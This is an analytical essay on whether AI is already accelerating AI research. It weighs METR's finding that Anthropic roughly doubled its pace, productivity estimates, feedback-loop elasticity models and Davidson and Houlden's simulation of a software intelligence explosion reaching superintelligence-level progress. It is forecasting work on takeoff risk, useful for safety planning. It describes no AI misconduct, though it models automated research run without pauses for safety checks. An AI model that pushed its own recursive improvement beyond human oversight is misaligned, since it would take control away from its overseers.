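The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of how well they performed. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is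 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and said a speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

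### How METR measured the pace

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one ability score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
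| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include.

The result also depends on an assumption about how much the benchmark tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark rises from 60 to 80 percent. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could explain the rise, but if their difficulty varies widely, the model must have improved a lot. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Chalmers's warning about scales therefore applies here, since progress that doubled on one scale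 of ability may have barely changed on another.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with those companies' models misleading. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also fairly slow, so a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

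A single jump in capability could produce a similar pattern, because one especially good model can make a trend look steeper. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models more capable than its earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results from the public models alone, but says the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

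There may have been both a one-time jump and a faster pace of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data well. The distinction matters for forecasts because the gain from a faster pace keeps growing, unlike the gain from a single jump.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

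METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, which is the lower estimate, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

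METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The AI systems mostly helped people do research. They could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

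METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a twofold speedup is enough to rule out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not claims that a shortage of compute will start to matter somewhat later. Even ruling out those strongest claims is a little too strong a conclusion for a software intelligence explosion, because developers' supply of chips was growing throughout this period.

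### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

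According to Brinsa, an earlier Anthropic report, published in August, described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold, but the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

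METR's conclusion therefore deserves more weight than the AECI figures alone would support, but only as far as one trusts METR's judgement. METR has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. But it does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

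### How many research tasks agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at the work that researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. This gap is consistent with the importance of quick, clear feedback, although OpenAI's figures do not show why the rates differ.

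A success rate is not a speedup, because people have to explain the tasks, check the results and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. At a 46 percent success rate, the task takes an average of 112 minutes of the person's time, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast:

| Success rate | Average time for the person | Speedup |
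|---|---|---|
| 23% | 154 minutes | 1.2 |
| 25% (inference code) | 150 minutes | 1.2 |
| 46% | 112 minutes | 1.6 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 53 minutes | 3.4 |

If checking the work took an hour, giving an AI a task with a 25 percent chance of success would waste time. An unnoticed mistake could waste far more time, especially in a long training run.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise exaggerates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, but understates it if they now trust the agents with harder work. The figures also leave out most of the longer work of choosing a research direction and deciding what a surprising result means.

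OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. But these figures measure how much AI goes into research, not how much it speeds research up, and an agent that repeatedly fails at a task can also run up a large bill.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. The company said this overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers are only one input to progress.

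Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code might mean for research. He wrote in a personal capacity, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In the simplest version, researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else:

researcher's output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

Each doubling of code then raises a researcher's output by 41 percent. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so output rises to 2.83 times its old level (8^0.5).

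The company's research speeds up less than its researchers do, because progress also depends on compute for experiments, which better coding does not supply. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an eightfold increase in code, which multiplies labour by 2.83, makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

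The 2.83 figure changes surprisingly little with how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so coding speed must have risen more than eightfold to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, researchers write code 23 times as fast but spend only 17 percent of their time on it, and their output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of their time coding, and a smaller increase in speed produces the same amount of code.

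The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may help most with code that matters little, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate for researchers to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the estimate for researchers falls to about 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would be a company-wide speedup of 1.4 to 1.5.

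Researchers may also write code that they would once have skipped as barely worth the effort. Kwa's examples from METR include an elaborate viewer for a project's dependencies and a complete rework of the statistics for one sanity check. A reader of Kwa's post described a related problem in product development, where faster coding let a team test more ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

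Allowing for all this, Kwa thinks coding agents probably made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that coding took up half of the researchers' time, a figure Kwa chose because the people he asked found it plausible. Help with reading, planning or analysis would raise the estimate.

### What researchers say about their own speed

The simplest way to measure the effect of AI is to ask the people who use it, and their answers are much higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had increased their output fourfold. But the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April, said that the effect on overall progress was "well short of" a doubling and came mostly from faster engineering, not better research judgement. In October, staff who voted with emoji in informal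 Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

These figures can be consistent with a twofold increase in progress, since a researcher who finishes coding in an hour may still wait days for a training run. But they may also be unreliable measures of individual speed. METR gave the Slack polls little weight because people had not thought carefully about their votes. In May 2026 METR had criticised another Anthropic staff survey, which the company used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the questions were poorly worded, the answer options were poorly chosen, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

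People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned which tasks open-source developers would do with early-2025 AI tools and which they would do without them. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

We can infer little from that result about how fast researchers work with the far more capable models of late 2026. According to Kwa, participants in a later METR survey reported gains of around twofold, and METR could no longer run a randomised trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. A trial limited to the tasks developers would still do by hand would probably understate the benefit, because it would leave out the work where AI helps most.

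### How much faster researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, approached the question from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the twofold increase in progress and works back to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and software. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if each contributed half of past progress, software now has to improve three times as fast.
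2. Software progress depends on both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour, because the pace rises only with its square root.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Researchers therefore need more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra puts the software speedup at 2 to 3 times, a range that allows for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. This requires 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, and might require about 10 times as much after several months of faster progress. Cotra's estimate is higher than Kwa's partly because it refers to October rather than the second quarter, and partly because Cotra counts training compute as a separate source of progress that AI has not sped up.

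Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the polls were very informal and the calculation squares any error in the software speedup. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis of all developers, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour rise about 3.2-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The public evidence thus fits researchers getting anywhere from about three to ten times as much done.

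## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even if researchers get ten times as much done, the loop may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of ability × ability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

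Suppose a developer makes its software 1 percent more efficient. The developer can then train a slightly more capable model on the same chips. That model adds to research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiments, and the extra effort makes the software more efficient again. The returns to research (r) measure the size of this further gain, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the further gain is more than 1 percent, progress accelerates even with chips and staff fixed, and if it is less, the effect dies away.

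### What one point of ability has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues had usable data for two of the three elasticities. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they measured ability with the ECI. Doubling a model's training compute typically raises its ECI score by about 4.5 points, an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

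The remaining elasticity, x, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

So one more point has to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has published that measurement, but there is a rough average for a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their output, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points.

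Even 9 percent is probably too high for the period. It relies on people's estimates of their own speed. It also treats a gain in researchers' output as an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs compute. The table shows what happens if the true gain was 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimated, and if labour has a weight of 0.55 (from Greenblatt's formula) or one third (researchers' share of development costs). The last column is the product of the three elasticities.

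| Gain in researchers' output | Weight of labour | Research effort gained per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | 0.55 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.55 | 3% | 0.20 |
| 2.5-fold | One third | 2% | 0.12 |

Data on how companies use their compute point to a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company divides its budget efficiently, x equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one ECI point measured in inference compute. Older estimates imply that a point is worth about as much as a 15 to 30 percent increase in compute.

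When they wrote, no company had published the spending share. Two days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular measures of how much research AI performs and how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July. If all of that was inference, x was at most 2 to 4 percent. For x to reach 15 percent, AI researchers would need to account for half of all research spending, even at the high end of the estimates for what a point is worth.

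### Why the answer could already be different

The first row's 0.56 is an average over 16 points, so it doesn't show whether x changed during that period. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 points, the figure for those points would be 1.1, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding models also suggests that AI labour has become more valuable.

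In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also conclude that the research gain per ECI point must have been growing recently. If that growth continued in a straight line, AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Both dates come from extending a trend that nobody has measured directly for more than a short period.

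The threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency rises 10-fold a year. If so, and if research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed it, though none of the corrected estimates would. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many new algorithms help only with more training compute. If that is right, better software adds less ability on a fixed number of chips than the figure of 6.5 assumes, and the threshold rises.

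Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, but they do not rule out that it soon will be. The evidence supports their conclusion about the current loop fairly well for the period up to mid-2026. It is a much weaker guide to the end of the year, because x, the number that matters most, may also be changing fastest.

### More kinds of work, and cheaper work

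*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, distinguishes AI taking over new kinds of research from AI doing more of what it could already do, a difference that a single ability score cannot show. The paper models research as many complementary tasks. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of inference compute) to improve fast enough.

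If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only about 6-fold under the paper's central assumptions, because people still have to do the other half. But if AI takes over more tasks without getting cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips supplies a fixed amount of AI labour, spread ever more thinly. The two conditions are:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

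capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. All the growth rates are logarithmic.

Efficiency was growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are the ratio of the natural logs of these growth factors, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

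Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. The times people took on METR's test tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. These figures imply that the human-only share shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year, above the 0.34 needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

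Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Condition | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49 percent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which come from published studies that disagree widely, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

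The efficiency estimate could easily fall on either side of the threshold. It averages four studies, one of which found growth of only about 9 percent a year. Leaving that study out raises the returns to 1.26. Counting the growth of experimental compute as part of research effort lowers them to 0.80.

The capability estimate looks safer, but it depends on how much research time goes to very long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the distribution to just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour lowers the estimate from 3.45 to about 1.4. The test tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

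The model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, which may understate the benefit. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

This result seems more favourable to an explosion than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but both can be right, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough later. Their calculation concerns how much a better model adds to research now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading if recent trends continue and the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

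### How an acceleration could stay partial

AI progress might accelerate in some areas and lag in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Better algorithms could make AI better at finding further improvements to algorithms. AI could also improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, because computers can check the results quickly. It might improve much more slowly at work that requires judgement or that requires data developers don't have.

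They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. METR's evidence cannot rule this out, because its finding of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. The ECI has the same limitation because it combines benchmarks, which must be scorable.

Narrow progress could also spread to tasks that are hard to score. An AI that searches for ways to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that can update its weights while it works, and either would help with those tasks. It is an open question whether a narrow system could make such discoveries, and the agents in the NanoGPT contests have not made any on that scale.

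An acceleration could also end early because AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient:

| Improvement in the part AI can help with | Improvement in overall efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold |

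Progress is fast at first, then almost stops once the part that isn't improving accounts for nearly all of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress also slows when a component is close to its own limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

The loop could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt and then stop meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where tests take few resources, such as making models faster to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. A series of spurts could still add up to a long acceleration if AI learned to ease each new bottleneck.

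### The sceptics' case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a gap he thinks is too large to close soon. The corrected figures above lead to a similar estimate, since a strength of 0.20 would have to rise 5-fold and one of 0.12 about 8-fold.

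Naam expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that impressive results hide sharply diminishing returns. In his view, developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps ever better AI, just to keep up the present pace. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

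Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but that argument weakened in November, when METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. The estimate of 5 to 10 does not depend on that argument, but it does depend on old values of x. If x has risen severalfold since the period the estimate is based on, much of the gap has already closed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, makes a less mathematical case in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Lambert accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects each round of self-improvement to lose some of its effect as agents duplicate work and systems become more complicated.

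He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. The patent figures are weak evidence about AI for the same reason as Thorstad's figures on drugs and crops, since a new patent does not create more inventors.

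Lambert's argument from practice is stronger. Agents do well when they can improve a single number, but a good model has to do well on many measures at once, including some that nobody can define precisely. In the training after pretraining, he says, over 90 percent of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging other abilities. The best researchers know how to make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from lowering one score. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

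However, AI has apparently sped up progress even though people still choose and combine the ideas. Lambert's argument is therefore a better reason to think that AI cannot yet run the loop alone than to think that the loop must stay weak.

He also predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. As with Chalmers's example, that depends on the scale. A straight line on the ECI means effective compute is growing exponentially, because each doubling adds the same number of points.

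### Does a doubled pace show that the loop sustains itself?

Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from METR's results. If AI has already made researchers several times as productive, the next models should help them more, so they would build the following models even sooner. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra and Naam agree that AI may have to help more and more just to maintain the pace, but they disagree about whether its help will grow faster than that. Cotra says the extrapolation holds if the acceleration compounds, and the doubled pace alone is not enough to show that it will.

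The reason is that a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal while chips and staff keep growing. Suppose the strength of the loop is 0.5. Each 1 percent of progress that people and chips bring about then leads to another 0.5 percent, which leads to 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If the strength stays the same, the pace therefore settles at:

pace with the loop = pace without the loop ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

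| Strength of the loop | Pace of software progress, as a multiple of the pace without the loop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

This leaves out the growth of training compute, which would add to the effect. Cotra estimates that AI has made software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, and a loop with a strength of 0.5 to 0.67 would be enough to maintain that pace. If the supply of chips and the number of staff then stopped growing, progress would slow, although AI would still be helping.

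But a much stronger loop would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated. The difference would show in whether the pace levels off, and a single year of data is too short to reveal that. Still, the result surprised many people who expected a weak loop. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' earlier forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's report. These misses are a good reason to raise estimates of the loop's strength, though not necessarily above 1.

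Growth in chips may also explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate implies. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas.

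If AI doubled researchers' output and Anthropic also doubled its research compute, 55 percent of the resulting gain would come from labour under Greenblatt's formula. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from METR's 80 percent to 44 percent. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, instead of 1.7 times.

This is an inference from what a sensible company would do, because Anthropic's figures for research compute over the period are not public. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments cannot also serve customers, so Anthropic may have expanded research compute by less than the argument assumes. If so, AI's share would be higher.

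Anthropic's total compute grew greatly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. Some of this growth comes from better AI, which brings in customers and investment that pay for more chips.

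Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a larger version of their model. The loop could make an acceleration self-sustaining even if the software loop alone were too weak. But it can go only as fast as companies can raise money and factories can make chips, so it would not produce a software intelligence explosion.

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note it would be expensive with human researchers. Companies could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could run one whenever it has a new model that only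 some of its researchers can use.

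## How fast and how far could a takeoff go before it slowed?

The loop would probably be strongest once AI could do all the work of AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates progress from that point with a fixed stock of chips. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

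A "year of progress" here means the gains from compute and software in a year at the 2020 to 2024 pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it did then.

### The inputs

The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Four uncertain numbers determine what happens next:

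| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Computer vision data, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with how people learn |
| Doublings of the pace per doubling of AI labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated work and the need for experiments |

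Researchers who estimated the total initial speed-up directly said 10-fold, while estimates for each source of it multiplied to 28-fold. In the economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and the two together make it 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements.

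For r, they started with the computer vision estimate of 1.4, raised it to 4, and then cut it to 1.2, mostly for the reasons Eth and Davidson gave, but also because returns would have worsened by 2030. They measured the distance to the limits in years of progress, counting each tenfold gain in efficiency as one year because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

The simulation lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. The time for each doubling follows from the one before:

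next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Doublings get shorter while r is above 1 and longer once it falls below 1.

### One run by hand

Suppose every input has its median value. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where one doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11.4 days. With r at 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 2^−0.05 times as long as the first. That is 3.4 percent less time, or 11.0 days.

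A year of overall progress equals eight of these doublings, which puts the limit 88 doublings away. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Years of progress gained | r | Doubling time | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 9 days | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 9 days | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 14 days | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15.1 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 79 days | 26.4 |

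The first 12 months bring 4.4 years of progress. The feedback loop adds only 0.4 years of this, since a constant eightfold speed-up would have brought 4 years. At its fastest, progress is only a third faster than at the start. After six years' worth of progress, software is improving only slightly faster than it did before AI took over the research.

The next table shows the progress made in the first 12 months when one input changes and the others stay at their medians.

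| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| r | 1.0 years | 11.0 years |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| p | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The value of r matters most. If r is 3.6, progress accelerates so much that software reaches its limit in about eight months. If r is 0.4, progress slows so quickly that, even with the eightfold start, the year brings no more progress than a year did before.

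### What the full simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

| Progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, going from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, took about three years, and going from GPT-3.5 to o3 took about three more. Davidson and Houlden use estimates by Ryan Greenblatt to give a rough sense of what six years of progress might do. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would surpass a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a typical one.

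No run of the simulation could produce thirty years of progress in one year, because none had more than 16 years of progress left to make. Davidson and Houlden say that such a jump would require either a gain of 30 orders of magnitude in software efficiency or a new paradigm that improves AI without much more effective compute. They consider the new paradigm more likely, but the simulation cannot be used to estimate its probability.

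Keeping compute fixed makes the results conservative in one respect, because companies would probably keep adding chips. But the simulation also assumes that more AI labour always speeds up research, even if the number of experiments stays the same, which corresponds to a ρ of 0 in the formula for compute bottlenecks. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, the 5.7-fold maximum would rule out even the median speed-up.

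Two variants gave similar estimates for three years of progress in one year. Allowing time to retrain models barely changed the results. When AI took over the research gradually, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, probably because Davidson and Houlden also gave that variant a higher r and more room for improvement.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

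Critics argue that the simulation looks much more rigorous than its inputs are. One input is an estimate that better study material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and one reader asked why it could not be 3,000 times, or 3 million. The same reader pointed out that about half of the estimates of the initial speed-up were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories.

Davidson agreed that the limits of software are especially uncertain and that a wider range would be reasonable, but he replied that a precise model still helps because readers can change the assumptions and see what follows. He also argued that some evidence is informative, such as signs that r may already be below 1. The paper warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

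Davidson also tested the objection by making the upper limit a million times higher. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The forecast of more than three years therefore depends little on the limits and more on r and the initial speed-up, so the reliance on a few employees' guesses is the more serious problem.

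### A faster pace without a sudden jump

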